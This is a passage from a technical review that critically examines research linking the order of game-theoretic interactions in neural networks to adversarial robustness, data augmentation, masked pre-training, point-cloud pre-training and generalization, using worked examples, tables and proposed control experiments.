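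*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* attributes robustness to the opposite end of the scale. The researchers compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of six image classifiers, and repeated the analysis on a network for three-dimensional shapes. They used PGD attacks that could change each pixel by up to 13% of its range, and matched the attacks so that each did similar damage to the network's scores.

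In an ordinary ResNet-18, the attacks barely changed interactions below context order $0.5n$, but at $0.95n$ they lowered the average interaction from 0.01 to −0.059. High orders carry little weight in the output (the weight at $0.95n$ is about a twentieth of the lowest order's), so the researchers also measured the weighted changes. The high orders still accounted for most of the damage in ordinary networks.

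Part of this result may come from how attacks are optimized. At context order 0 only two patches of the attacked image are visible, and at $0.95n$ almost the whole image is. Attacks are optimized on the whole image, so they need not work when only two patches are visible. Optimizing them on half-masked images would test this explanation. If the damage then moved to lower context orders, high orders would not be inherently more vulnerable.

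The paper offers a similar theoretical explanation, that high-order interactions are affected more because their contexts contain more of the perturbation. But *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) found that larger interactions were less stable under random noise even though the ratio of noise to signal was about the same at every size. The amount of noise therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern, at least for interactions ordered by size. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) reports that larger interactions are also less robust to attack, so the pattern doesn't depend on one definition of order.

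### What adversarial training changes

After adversarial training, high orders were less vulnerable, and low and middle orders took a larger share of the damage. To explain this, the researchers measured how consistently a pair acts across different contexts of the same size:

$$D^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}_{x,i,j}\left[\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\,|\Delta_{ij}(S)|}\right].$$

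If a pair has a joint effect of 3 in one context and −1 in another, the average is 1, the average magnitude is 2, and the pair scores 50%. A pair whose effect always has the same sign scores 100%.

Adversarially trained networks scored higher, especially at low context orders. The researchers conclude that these networks' low-order interactions are specific to a category, which makes attacks harder. For example, to make a network classify a peacock as a bicycle, an attacker has to build the bicycle from small features, which is difficult when those features clearly belong to a peacock.

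But a pair of patches can be consistent without being specific to one category. Two patches of water could raise the scores for both "duck" and "boat" in every context, and would then be 100% consistent for both. Testing the claim would require also measuring how strongly the same pair supports other categories. Adversarial training also makes a network respond less sharply to small changes in its input, which could make pairs more consistent without making them more specific.

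The paper proposes no interaction penalty. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* gives some evidence on cause. Its networks trained to use low-order interactions resisted PGD attacks best on two tabular datasets.

### Two opposite explanations of Cutout

The adversarial account and the augmentation account contradict each other most directly on Cutout. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation* treats it as a form of input dropout that removes high-order interactions and so supposedly makes networks robust. Liu and colleagues also treat it as dropout, but conclude that it suppresses low-order interactions and makes middle- and high-order ones relatively stronger. Both papers use context order and build on the work of Zhang and colleagues on dropout.

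Only Liu and colleagues measured networks trained with Cutout, so the direction of effect they report has better support. But the attack error was 96.0% with Cutout and 85.7% without it, which contradicts the benefit both papers claim.

The experiment in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation* used masking on finished networks instead. The researchers took attacked images that a network had misclassified, masked part of each one, and counted how many the network then classified correctly:

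| Network | Cutout, 25% of pixels | Random pixels, 10% | Random pixels, 20% | Random pixels, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7.1% | 19.6% | 35.6% | 44.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 10.6% | 28.5% | 45.5% | 52.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 11.3% | 27.2% | 46.2% | 56.4% |

They take the better results from dropping random pixels as evidence that removing high-order interactions counters the attack. However, they filled each dropped pixel with the average of its neighbors, which smooths the image and erases fine adversarial changes directly. Masking a single square leaves the changes in the other three quarters of the image untouched. A light blur without masking would be a useful control.

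### Masked image modeling and middle context orders

Masked image modeling hides a large part of an image, often 60% or 70%, and trains a network to reconstruct it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*, argue that the benefit comes from middle context orders rather than from good reconstruction. They divided images into 196 patches and measured $J$ in a vision transformer (ViT-S) and a ResNet-50. Pre-training raised the relative strength of context orders between $0.05n$ and $0.5n$ (about 10 to 98 patches) in the transformer, and between $0.1n$ and $0.55n$ in the ResNet.

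The proposed reason is that the network has to predict hidden patches from a medium number of visible ones. At a mask rate of 60%, about 78 of the 196 patches remain visible, which is within both ranges. If so, a mask rate of 90%, which leaves about 20 patches, should move the increase to lower context orders.

A single positive interaction, whether among three patches or fifty, most strengthens the interaction between any two of its patches at the highest context order, where all its patches are sure to be visible. A middle context order therefore doesn't imply a medium-sized pattern, though Li, Wu and colleagues interpret middle orders as shapes and edges, and low ones as texture. Middle orders can be stronger than high ones only if additional patches cancel some of the effect, as redundant evidence does. A network that has learned to fill gaps may well have more redundancy, but this doesn't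 mean it has learned larger features.

The paper's method, A²MIM, modifies the existing SimMIM method in three ways. It fills hidden patches with the image's average color, adds the learned marker for hidden patches at an intermediate layer, and adds a loss based on spatial frequency. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). The loss compares the waves in the reconstruction with those in the original and gives more weight to the frequencies with the largest errors.

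Li, Wu and colleagues hypothesize that medium frequencies correspond to middle-order interactions. However, frequency describes an image, while context order describes how a network uses it. A network can detect fine stripes from one patch or require them to cover the whole image. A gain from the frequency loss is therefore only indirect evidence for the account, because the loss does not penalize interactions themselves. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation* reports that high-order interactions distinguish attacked images better than frequency does, which would be surprising if the two were equivalent.

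Accuracy after fine-tuning rose with each change or stayed level:

| Version | ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | ViT-S, ImageNet-100 | ViT-B, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIM | 87.75 | 78.2 | 85.10 | 83.1 |
| Average color | 88.19 | 78.4 | 85.27 | 83.2 |
| With frequency loss | 88.73 | 78.6 | 86.41 | 83.4 |
| With marker at intermediate layer | 88.86 | 78.8 | 86.62 | 83.5 |

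On ImageNet-1K, the larger dataset, the frequency loss added 0.2 points in both networks. Compared with SimMIM, the complete method, A²MIM, increased the relative strength of interactions with context orders between $0.2n$ and $0.6n$, so the change in interactions and the gain in accuracy occurred together. But SparK, which adapts masked modeling to convolutional networks differently, outperformed A²MIM in all seven ResNet and ConvNeXt models compared. In ResNet-50, SparK reached 80.6% and A²MIM reached 80.4%.

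The account also does not easily explain why pre-training helps some architectures more than others. It added more than 2 points to transformers but only about 1 to convolutional networks, and ResNets gained little or even lost accuracy when pre-training lasted 800 passes or more. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that convolution limits the learning of middle-order interactions. This hypothesis is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and their own measurements show middle-order interactions rising in ResNet-50 as well.

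### Point clouds and large interactions

A point cloud represents a three-dimensional object as a set of points. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Self-supervised Pre-training Methods for 3D Point Clouds*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2025) studied five methods that pre-train networks on tasks such as reconstructing hidden points or reassembling shuffled parts. They divided each object into 12 regions, masked a region by moving its points to the center of the cloud, and calculated Harsanyi interactions. An interaction's order is the number of regions it involves, with one to four counted as low and nine to twelve as high.

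All five methods strengthened the large interactions and generally weakened the small ones, relative to the average. Longer pre-training increased the effect. Li, Ruan and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy that goes with strong large interactions to the fact that an overall shape is more informative than a local one, which is often ambiguous. For example, the stem of a plant can resemble the leg of a stool.

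Other experiments in the paper cast doubt on this explanation. As the fine-tuning data increased from 1% to 100%, the accuracy advantage of a pre-trained network shrank from 8.5 points to 0.2, even though its advantage in the strength of large interactions, the supposed mechanism, widened. According to the paper's supplementary material, more data also strengthened large interactions in networks without pre-training, so this strengthening may be a general result of learning the task.

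Transfer to a different dataset was worse still. On ShapeNet objects from eight categories shared by both datasets, a network pre-trained with the CrossPoint method and fine-tuned on all of ModelNet40 was 14.7 points less accurate than one without pre-training. With 1% of the fine-tuning data, it was 8.9 points more accurate. Li, Ruan and colleagues attribute the drop to excessively strong large interactions. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the supplement, which says that CrossPoint pre-trained the network on ShapeNet objects. This should have helped, so something else may have gone wrong during fine-tuning.

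### A loss that rewards large interactions

Li, Ruan and colleagues built a loss that should reproduce the benefit without pre-training. They sample three separate small sets of regions and reward the network when the interaction of their union is stronger than the interactions of the parts:

$$L' = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(|I(S_1)| + |I(S_2)| + |I(S_3)|\big) - |I(S_1 \cup S_2 \cup S_3)|.$$

For the running example $2a + 3ab + 4abc$, with one variable in each set, the loss is 2/3 − 4, or about −3.3. The pairwise term does not contribute. Multiplying the function by ten lowers the loss to about −33, so a network can reduce it just by producing larger scores. The union is also often smaller than intended. If each set is equally likely to contain one, two, three or four regions, the union reaches nine regions only 31% of the time.

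The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Network | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.2 | 68.0 |
| PointNet with the loss | 90.1 | 69.0 |
| DGCNN | 92.5 | 78.1 |
| DGCNN with the loss | 93.3 | 79.4 |
| DGCNN with pre-training | 92.6 to 94.2 | 83.5 to 85.6 |

On the computer-generated objects of ModelNet40, the loss does about as well as pre-training, as Li, Ruan and colleagues claim. On ScanObjectNN, which contains scans of real objects, the loss adds 1.3 points while pre-training adds 5.4 to 7.5, so most of the benefit of pre-training there must come from something the loss does not reproduce. The loss also needs careful tuning. Doubling its weight from the best value lowered accuracy on ModelNet40 from 93.3% to 91.3%, which is lower than the network's accuracy without the loss.

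The loss appears to do better at labeling the points in scans of rooms, where it raised DGCNN's overall accuracy from 84.1% to 86.8%. But the loss works only for classification, so the researchers first trained the network to classify ModelNet40 objects, a form of pre-training with labels, and then fine-tuned it on the rooms. Repeating both stages without the loss would show how much of the gain came from the extra training.

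### Can all the directions be right?

The claims are easier to compare side by side:

| Technique | Claimed change | Measure | Claimed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup, PixMix and others (Liu and colleagues) | Low orders fall, middle and high ones rise | Relative pair strength by context order | Robustness to corruption and attack |
| *MixBoost* | High orders fall, middle ones rise | Relative pair strength by context order | Robustness and accuracy |
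| Adversarial training (*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation*) | Low orders become category-specific, high ones less vulnerable | Signed pair strength and consistency by context order | Robustness to attack |
| Masked image modeling (Li, Wu and colleagues) | Middle orders rise | Relative pair strength by context order | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
| Point cloud pre-training (Li, Ruan and colleagues) | Large interactions rise, small ones fall | Relative Harsanyi strength by size | Accuracy after fine-tuning |

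Some of the disagreement comes from differences in measurement. For example, a positive interaction among nine patches scattered over an image of 196 is small by size, since it involves under 5% of the patches. But it is high by context order. For any two of the nine patches, a random context with half of the other patches in the image includes the remaining seven only 0.7% of the time, while a context with 90% of them includes all seven 48% of the time. If the patches are merged into 12 regions and the nine fall in different regions, the interaction becomes large by size too, so what counts as "low" or "high" also depends on how large the variables are. The definition of "middle" varies as well. It is $0.05n$–$0.5n$ for masked modeling and $0.2n$–$0.8n$ in the score used with MixBoost.

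The task may also matter. Recognizing a chair from a point cloud may require its overall shape, while resisting an attack may require small features that an attacker cannot easily change. If so, the accounts of adversarial training and point clouds could both be right. The same argument could reconcile the point cloud account with that of distillation, in which Wang and colleagues attribute the better performance of language models to sparser complex interactions.

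None of this resolves the conflict over Cutout, where the technique, definition of order and claimed benefit are the same. It also doesn't explain why *MixBoost* treats strong high-order interactions as a sign of robustness in PixMix but then improves robustness by suppressing them.

The explanations look at least partly fitted to known results. In each case, researchers started from techniques that already worked, measured how the interactions differed, and called that difference the reason for the success. Because interactions in three ranges of order can each rise or fall, researchers will nearly always find some difference. The new losses were a chance to test the explanations more directly, and all three brought gains. But the MixBoost loss acts on interactions of every size, and the A²MIM loss acts on frequencies. The point cloud loss comes closest to acting on the interactions named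 in its explanation, but it recovers at most a quarter of the benefit of pre-training on real scans.

If pre-training on point clouds strengthens large interactions, and large interactions are the easiest to attack, then pre-trained networks should be easier to fool than equally accurate networks without pre-training, and the gap should widen with longer pre-training. This prediction combines the accounts in two papers, neither of which tests it. When all of ModelNet40 is used for fine-tuning, the two kinds of network differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy, so they are well suited to the comparison.

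## Does interaction order determine how well a network generalizes?

Several accounts of training techniques assume that small interactions carry over to new data and large ones mostly don't. If this were true in general, any technique that suppresses large interactions should help networks generalize. Researchers have tested the assumption by comparing interactions in training and test data and by training networks with losses that favor chosen context orders.

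### Interactions in training and test data

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, treat an interaction as generalizable if its effects on training and test examples are similar. For each class, they average the Harsanyi interaction of every set over the training examples, and again over the test examples. They split each average into a positive and a negative part, so that opposite signs count as disagreement, and calculate the Jaccard similarity for all sets of one size:

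$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum \min(\text{train}, \text{test})}{\sum \max(\text{train}, \text{test})}.$$

For example, suppose two pairs of variables have average effects of 3 and −1 in the training data, and 2 and 1 in the test data. The minima add up to 2 and the maxima to 5, so the similarity is 40%.

In five networks trained on census records, television news and handwritten digits, larger interactions usually had lower similarity. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for image classifiers on four datasets and also counts OR interactions.

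However, the similarity can also fall because the averages are estimated from a limited number of examples. Suppose that every interaction of some size has a true average effect of 1 in both training and test data, but each estimate has a random error. The similarity is 89% if the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 56% if the standard deviation is 0.5. Interactions that vary more between examples therefore have a lower similarity, even if their true averages are the same in training and test data. Comparing one half of the training examples with the other half would show how much of the decline comes from estimation error.

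Other results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that it could be a large part. When they applied adversarial changes to the inputs, larger interactions changed sign more often. Under random noise, the variance of an interaction grew roughly exponentially with its size, as in the study of Bayesian networks. An unstable interaction is not necessarily over-fitted, because it can be just as unstable on the training examples.

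Experiments with wrong labels link large interactions to over-fitting more directly. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels wrong. Networks with more wrong labels usually had stronger large interactions and took longer to learn their final single-variable effects. But wrong labels force a network to memorize exceptions, so this doesn't show that large interactions are harmful when the labels are right. Late in training, networks learn more complex interactions that often generalize worse. Yet *Technical Report* (2025) describes the test loss as still falling then, and test accuracy also kept rising in the two-phase study of ordinary training.

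### Decays and spindles

Cheng and colleagues propose, more specifically, that the total strength of generalizable interactions decays as size increases, while that of non-generalizable interactions is "spindle-shaped", peaking at medium sizes. They model the non-generalizable interactions as random noise, whose total strength peaks at medium sizes for the same reason as that of an untrained network's interactions.

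They then fit the sum of a decay and a spindle to the interactions of real networks, and the fit was close. But they adjusted four numbers to match only twenty totals (positive and negative strength at each of ten sizes), and they took the shape of the decay from the fully trained network's own interactions.

Cheng and colleagues tested the spindle by adding random noise to the weights of trained networks, or adversarial changes to the inputs. The interactions changed in a spindle-shaped pattern, as they did when training continued until the networks over-fitted. Almost any diffuse disturbance would produce this shape. In the over-fitting experiment, they measured the absolute change in total strength at each size, so weakened interactions counted as newly emerged ones. They did not check in any of these experiments whether the interactions in the spindle are absent from the test data, which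 is what would make them non-generalizable.

The model also conflicts with the paper's measurements at the largest sizes, because measured similarity kept falling as size increased. Suppose a network has ten input variables, and generalizable strength starts at 100 for single variables and halves with each added variable, while every possible set contributes noise of 0.1. The generalizable share is 99% at size 1 and 20% at size 5, but rises to 66% at size 10 because there is only one possible set of that size. To avoid this rise, generalizable strength would have to fall about threefold with each added variable.

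Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes only a general trend and can't identify which individual interactions generalize. An interaction's size is therefore at best a rough guide to whether a network should discard it.

### The interaction bottleneck

The experiments that control interactions during training use context order instead of size. They build on *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, which measured $J^{(m)}$, the strength of pairs at context order $m$ relative to the average over all orders. With $n$ inputs, $J^{(m)}$ followed a U-shape: it was high for $m$ below about $0.1n$ and above about $0.9n$, and low around $0.5n$. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* extends the result to vision transformers, language models and point cloud networks. The U-shape was already present after ten passes through the training data.

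The researchers call it a bottleneck and argue that networks struggle to learn interactions of intermediate complexity. The strength of a pair at context order $m$ is an average over $\binom{n-2}{m}$ contexts, so its gradient is too. If the gradients from different contexts are independent and average zero, they largely cancel when there are many contexts. The strength of learning is then proportional to

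$$F^{(m)} = \frac{n-1-m}{n(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}}.$$

With 12 inputs, the number in the census data, the formula puts the strength of learning at 3% of its order-0 value at context order 5 and 9% at order 10. With 100 inputs, it gives about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ of the order-0 value at order 49, which would rule out any learning there. Because a network's features are redundant, the researchers replace $n$ with a much smaller effective number of inputs to match the measured curves, so this number must also be fitted.

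The assumption that gradients are independent across contexts is also doubtful. If a network is learning the coefficient in $3ab$, the gradient of the pair's joint effect is the same in every context, so the gradients don't cancel. Two large contexts that differ by one patch should also produce similar gradients.

The U-shape might come from how $J$ is calculated, because it averages the joint effect over contexts before taking the absolute value. Orders 0 and $n-2$ have only one context each, while the researchers sampled 100 contexts at most orders in between. If a pair's joint effect were equally strong in every context but had a random sign, its average over 100 contexts would be only about a tenth as strong as its effect in a single context. Low values at middle orders could therefore mean that joint effects vary in sign across contexts rather than that they are weak. Taking absolute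 values before averaging over contexts would distinguish these explanations.

### Losses for chosen context orders

To shift interactions towards chosen context orders, both papers use the outputs on two masked versions of each input. They pick a random set $S_1$ containing a fraction $r_1$ of the inputs, then add inputs to form a larger set $S_2$ containing a fraction $r_2$. The output difference is

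$$\Delta u(r_1, r_2) = \mathbb{E}_{S_1 \subset S_2}\Big[v(S_2) - \frac{r_2}{r_1}\,v(S_1)\Big].$$

The factor $r_2/r_1$ removes single-variable effects. If $r_1 = 0.3$ and $r_2 = 0.7$, on average 30% of these effects survive in the smaller set and 70% in the larger one, so multiplying the smaller set's output by 7/3 makes them equal. The weights for pairs follow from the formula for the average output when a fixed number of inputs survives. For 100 inputs, in units of 1/9,900, they are:

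| Context order | Larger set | Smaller set, times 7/3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 67.7 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 54 | 32.7 | 21.3 |
| 29 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 50 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| 69 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weight peaks near $r_1 n$ and disappears near $r_2 n$. About 41% of the total weight is on orders below 29, so the difference doesn't isolate the chosen range.

The researchers calculate $\Delta u$ separately for each class and convert the results into class probabilities. Their encouraging loss trains the network to classify correctly from these probabilities alone. Their penalizing loss pushes the probabilities towards being equal for all classes, so that $\Delta u$ carries no information about the answer. They added one of the losses to ordinary training to produce three kinds of image classifier:

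- Low-order networks had a penalty with $r_1 = 0.7$ and $r_2 = 1$.
- Middle-order networks had encouragement with $r_1 = 0.3$ and $r_2 = 0.7$.
- High-order networks had a penalty with $r_1 = 0$ and $r_2 = 0.5$. Since dividing by zero is impossible, $\Delta u$ becomes $v(S_2) - v(\emptyset)$.

The measured $J$ moved in the intended direction each time. In terms of interaction size, though, the losses act differently than their names suggest. With many inputs, a set of $k$ variables survives whole with probability of about $r^k$. This gives the share of each Harsanyi interaction that enters $\Delta u$:

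| Size of interaction | Low-order penalty | Middle-order encouragement | High-order penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 25% |
| 3 | 51% | 28% | 13% |
| 5 | 76% | 16% | 3% |
| 10 | 96% | 3% | 0.1% |

The low-order penalty comes closest to penalizing large interactions. Unlike the sampled Complex Interaction Penalty, it does not penalize single-variable effects. The middle-order loss mostly encourages interactions between two or three variables, and the high-order penalty most strongly penalizes the effects of single patches.

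### Similar accuracy at different orders

*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* gives these test accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Network | Normal | Low-order | Middle-order | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 88.52 | 86.97 | 86.65 | 88.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 90.50 | 89.99 | 90.29 | 90.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 90.61 | 89.74 | 90.03 | 90.79 |
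| Tiny ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.00 | 58.68 | 53.88 | 56.12 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16 | 56.16 | 55.60 | 55.84 | 55.36 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-19 | 52.56 | 55.04 | 53.36 | 53.28 |

The paper concludes that a network doesn't need interactions of any particular order to classify well. Accuracy is similar within most rows of the table, although AlexNet's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet varies by 4.8 points.

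On CIFAR-10, low-order networks were less accurate than normal ones in all three cases, while high-order networks were slightly more accurate. One would expect the opposite if large interactions mostly reflected over-fitting. On Tiny ImageNet, low-order networks gained about 2.5 points in two cases and lost 0.6 in the third. The accuracies on this dataset are all multiples of 0.04, which suggests 2,500 test images and a standard error of about one point. The gap between training and test loss was several times larger on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so if the gains are real, suppressing large interactions may help only when over-fitting is severe. Two datasets with one run per network are too few to settle this.

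*The Interaction Bottleneck* explains the similar accuracies as a trade-off in which high-order interactions help a network fit its training data but make it generalize worse. The explanation doesn't imply that these two effects should nearly cancel, so it would fit a small advantage for either kind of network equally well. If such different distributions of $J$ give nearly the same accuracy, we can't assume that a technique's effect on $J$ improves accuracy.

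### A smaller loss gap without better predictions

*The Interaction Bottleneck* nevertheless describes low-order networks as generalizing better, because their loss rises less between training and test data. The figures for AlexNet are:

| Network | CIFAR-10 training loss | CIFAR-10 loss gap | Tiny ImageNet training loss | Tiny ImageNet loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 0.093 | 0.384 | 0.188 | 1.66 |
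| Normal | 0.004 | 0.580 | 0.016 | 2.76 |
| High-order | 0.004 | 0.761 | 0.027 | 2.88 |

Lower confidence alone can shrink the gap between training and test loss. Suppose a network classifies every training image and 88% of test images correctly. It gives its chosen class a probability of 99.9%, and when it is wrong, it gives the correct class 0.05%. Its training loss is 0.001 and its loss gap is 0.91. If the network chooses the same classes with 95% confidence, and gives the correct class 2.5% when it is wrong, the training loss rises to 0.05 and the gap falls to 0.44.

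The low-order penalty encourages lower confidence because shrinking all of a network's class scores also brings the probabilities calculated from $\Delta u$ closer together. To separate the effect of confidence from that of interactions, the researchers could multiply each network's scores by a constant chosen on validation data, then compare the test losses again.

Confidence can't explain all of the results, though. On the Commercial dataset, where the task is to detect advertisements in television news, low-order networks also had much lower training accuracy, which rescaling the scores wouldn't change, so the penalty limits what these networks can fit. But their final test accuracy was again close to the other networks', so a smaller gap didn't mean better predictions on new data.

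### Training on masked inputs

Another problem is that both the losses and the measurement of $J$ use masked inputs. The high-order penalty requires a network to give uninformative predictions when half the patches are missing. A network could do this by detecting the average-colored patches that replace them and giving every class the same score, while processing complete images in the usual way. $J$ would then shift towards high orders, and accuracy on complete images would stay the same, as it did in the experiments. Measuring $J$ with a different baseline, such as blurred patches, would help show whether the network had learned only to detect the masking.

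The same problem affects the evidence that high-order networks rely more on an object's overall structure. That evidence comes from comparing accuracy on images with randomly masked patches against accuracy on images with only the edges masked, which leaves the central structure intact. High-order networks had the largest difference between the two, and low-order networks sometimes did better with random masking. But the high-order penalty discourages correct classification of randomly masked images, so it could create the difference without making the network more sensitive to structure.

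For adversarial attacks, the researchers used networks with five and eight layers on census records and the Commercial dataset. Accuracy under attack, in percent, was:

| Network | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercial, 5 layers | Commercial, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
| Normal | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
| Middle-order | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
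| High-order | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

These differences are large, especially on census records, and the ranking is the same in all four columns. But for this experiment the researchers trained the low-order networks with both losses, encouraging orders up to $0.5n$ and penalizing those above $0.6n$. Because $r_1 = 0$ in the encouraging loss, it trains the network to classify examples with half of their inputs masked, much like input dropout, while the high-order networks were penalized for classifying such examples. The researchers also used a loss weight of 10 for the low- and middle-order networks but 1 for the high-order ones.

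A useful control would train an ordinary network on the same half-masked examples with the usual classification loss. If it resisted attacks as well as the low-order networks, the masking would be enough to explain their advantage. The middle-order networks' low robustness on census records is also hard to explain by high-order interactions alone. Normal networks were much more robust there, even though they have strong high-order interactions on such data. The researchers write that order does not fully determine robustness.

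### When a task needs large interactions

Suppressing high-order interactions should do the most harm where the correct rule depends on many inputs together. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* suggests that this may be true of tabular data, because high-order interactions were stronger in tabular data than in images. However, low- and high-order networks had nearly equal test accuracy on the tabular datasets, which is evidence against this.

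Zhou and colleagues created a clearer case by training a five-layer network on all 1,024 on-off combinations of ten inputs. The correct output was 1 if every input in a chosen set was on, and 0 otherwise. The network usually learned small sets directly. For large sets, it first learned effects of smaller sets, then of larger ones, and later removed the mistaken small-set effects. Zhou and colleagues cite this indirect learning as a reason large interactions generalize poorly. But the network trained on every possible input, so the experiment shows that large interactions are hard to learn but doesn't test whether they fail on new data.

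To output exactly 1 and 0, the network does need the large interaction. A classifier doesn't, because it only has to put its score on the correct side of a threshold. With three inputs that are each 0 or 1, the score $2a + 2b + 2c - 5$ is positive only when all three are 1, and it contains no interactions at all. The same kind of score works for the rule that Lengerich and colleagues planted in newsgroup posts. Parity is different. A short calculation gives the highest possible accuracy on all eight combinations of three inputs:

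| Rule | Single effects only | Singles and pairs | All interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs are 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| An odd number of inputs is 1 (parity) | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |

So a rule can depend on many inputs without a classifier needing large interactions to apply it. A penalty that removed the three-way interaction from a classifier's score would lower accuracy on parity by at least 12.5 points, but it need not lower accuracy on the other rule. Training networks on both rules with the same penalty would therefore test whether the penalty does what its designers intend, and the right answer is known before training starts.

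## Measurement problems and rival explanations

Even when researchers know the right answer in advance, as with the parity rule, their results depend on the baseline, the scaling of the output and the choice of variables. These choices affect the evidence for every technique. Dropout also has rival explanations that don't involve interactions.

### The choice of baseline

Suppose that a network computes the product $ab$ and both inputs equal 1. With a baseline of 0, masking either input gives an output of 0, so the Harsanyi interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With a baseline of −1, masking one input gives −1 and masking both gives 1, so the interaction is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. For baselines $r_a$ and $r_b$ it is

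$$(a - r_a)(b - r_b),$$

which depends on how far the inputs lie from the baseline as well as on the network.

The baseline also affects how large the interactions appear to be. For the running example $2a + 3ab + 4abc$ with all inputs at 1, the total interaction strength divides as follows:

| Baseline | Single variables | Pairs | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 19% | 43% | 38% |
| 0 | 22% | 33% | 44% |
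| 0.5 | 59% | 33% | 7% |

Using the same baseline for two networks doesn't solve the problem. If training changes a network from $3ab$ to $2ab + 4abc$, the interaction of the pair $(a, b)$ falls from 3 to 2 with a baseline of 0, but rises from 0.75 to 1 with a baseline of 0.5.

Wang and colleagues concede that every way of masking has weaknesses. Replacing parts of an image with average or zero values can add artificial signals, such as gray or black dots, and blurring leaves the broad patterns in place. For text they use a mask token, which they say removes a word's meaning without creating unnatural input. That claim is reasonable for BERT, which was trained on masked text. But GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA were trained on ordinary text, so a mask token is unfamiliar to them. Wang and colleagues refer readers to another section for the token they used in each model, but that section doesn't name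 one.

Ren and colleagues cite earlier work in which their group learned an "optimal" baseline instead of picking one. This is less arbitrary, but if each network gets its own baseline, a difference between two networks may come from the baselines. It would be safer to repeat each comparison with several baselines and trust only the differences that appear with all of them.

### Techniques that train on masked inputs

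Dropout, Cutout and masked image modeling, like the losses for chosen context orders, train a network on the kind of masked input that researchers use to measure interactions. Ordinary training does not determine how a network responds to such inputs.

Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are always −1 or +1 in real data, and compare two networks:

$$f = ab, \qquad g = ab + 5(1-a^2)(1-b^2).$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ agree on every real input, because $a^2$ and $b^2$ are both 1 there and the extra term disappears. With a baseline of 0, however, $g$ outputs 5 when both inputs are masked. At (1, 1), the interaction is therefore 1 in $f$ and 6 in $g$. If dropout turned $g$ into $f$, the measured interaction would fall by 83% without changing any output on real data.

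The risk is greatest in the dropout study by Zhang and colleagues, because their baseline for hidden units is zero, the same value that dropout assigns. They justify it by noting that activations after a ReLU are usually non-negative, which makes zero a natural "off" value. This is reasonable for a single unit, but only a network trained with dropout has regularly had a random half of a layer set to zero during training.

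Masked training could also make interactions look sparser. Cheng and colleagues explain that the proof of sparsity assumes a network behaves smoothly on randomly masked inputs. Training on such inputs may produce this smoothness.

In their experiments on pure noise, Lengerich and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting decision trees to the network's output instead of masking inputs. They also found that input dropout suppresses large interactions most, so this part of the first link doesn't depend on masking. For hidden units, researchers could replace each masked unit's value with its value on another image. If dropout still weakened the interactions, familiarity with zeros would be a less likely explanation.

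### Confidence and normalization

Multiplying a network's scores by ten multiplies its interactions by ten, even though the network still chooses the same classes. Log-odds can also grow a lot when a classifier becomes more confident. When a probability rises from 90% to 99%, the log-odds rise from 2.2 to 4.6. If the pattern of interactions stays the same and the fully masked output is zero, every interaction more than doubles.

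Most papers therefore normalize, but in different ways. Zhang and colleagues divide by a gap between class scores, and Wang and colleagues divide by the strongest interaction in each input. Papers that use the ratio $J$ divide by the average strength over all context orders. Cheng and colleagues instead count an interaction as salient if it exceeds 2% of the average difference in output between unmasked and fully masked inputs.

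To see what division does, suppose that a technique halves the three-way interaction in $2a + 3ab + 4abc$ and leaves everything else alone. The total output falls from 9 to 7. The table uses this total in place of the gap between classes:

| Divided by | $ab$, before and after | $abc$, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 → 3 | 4 → 2 |
| Total output | 0.33 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.29 |
| Strongest interaction | 0.75 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.67 |
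| Average strength | 1.00 → 1.29 | 1.33 → 0.86 |

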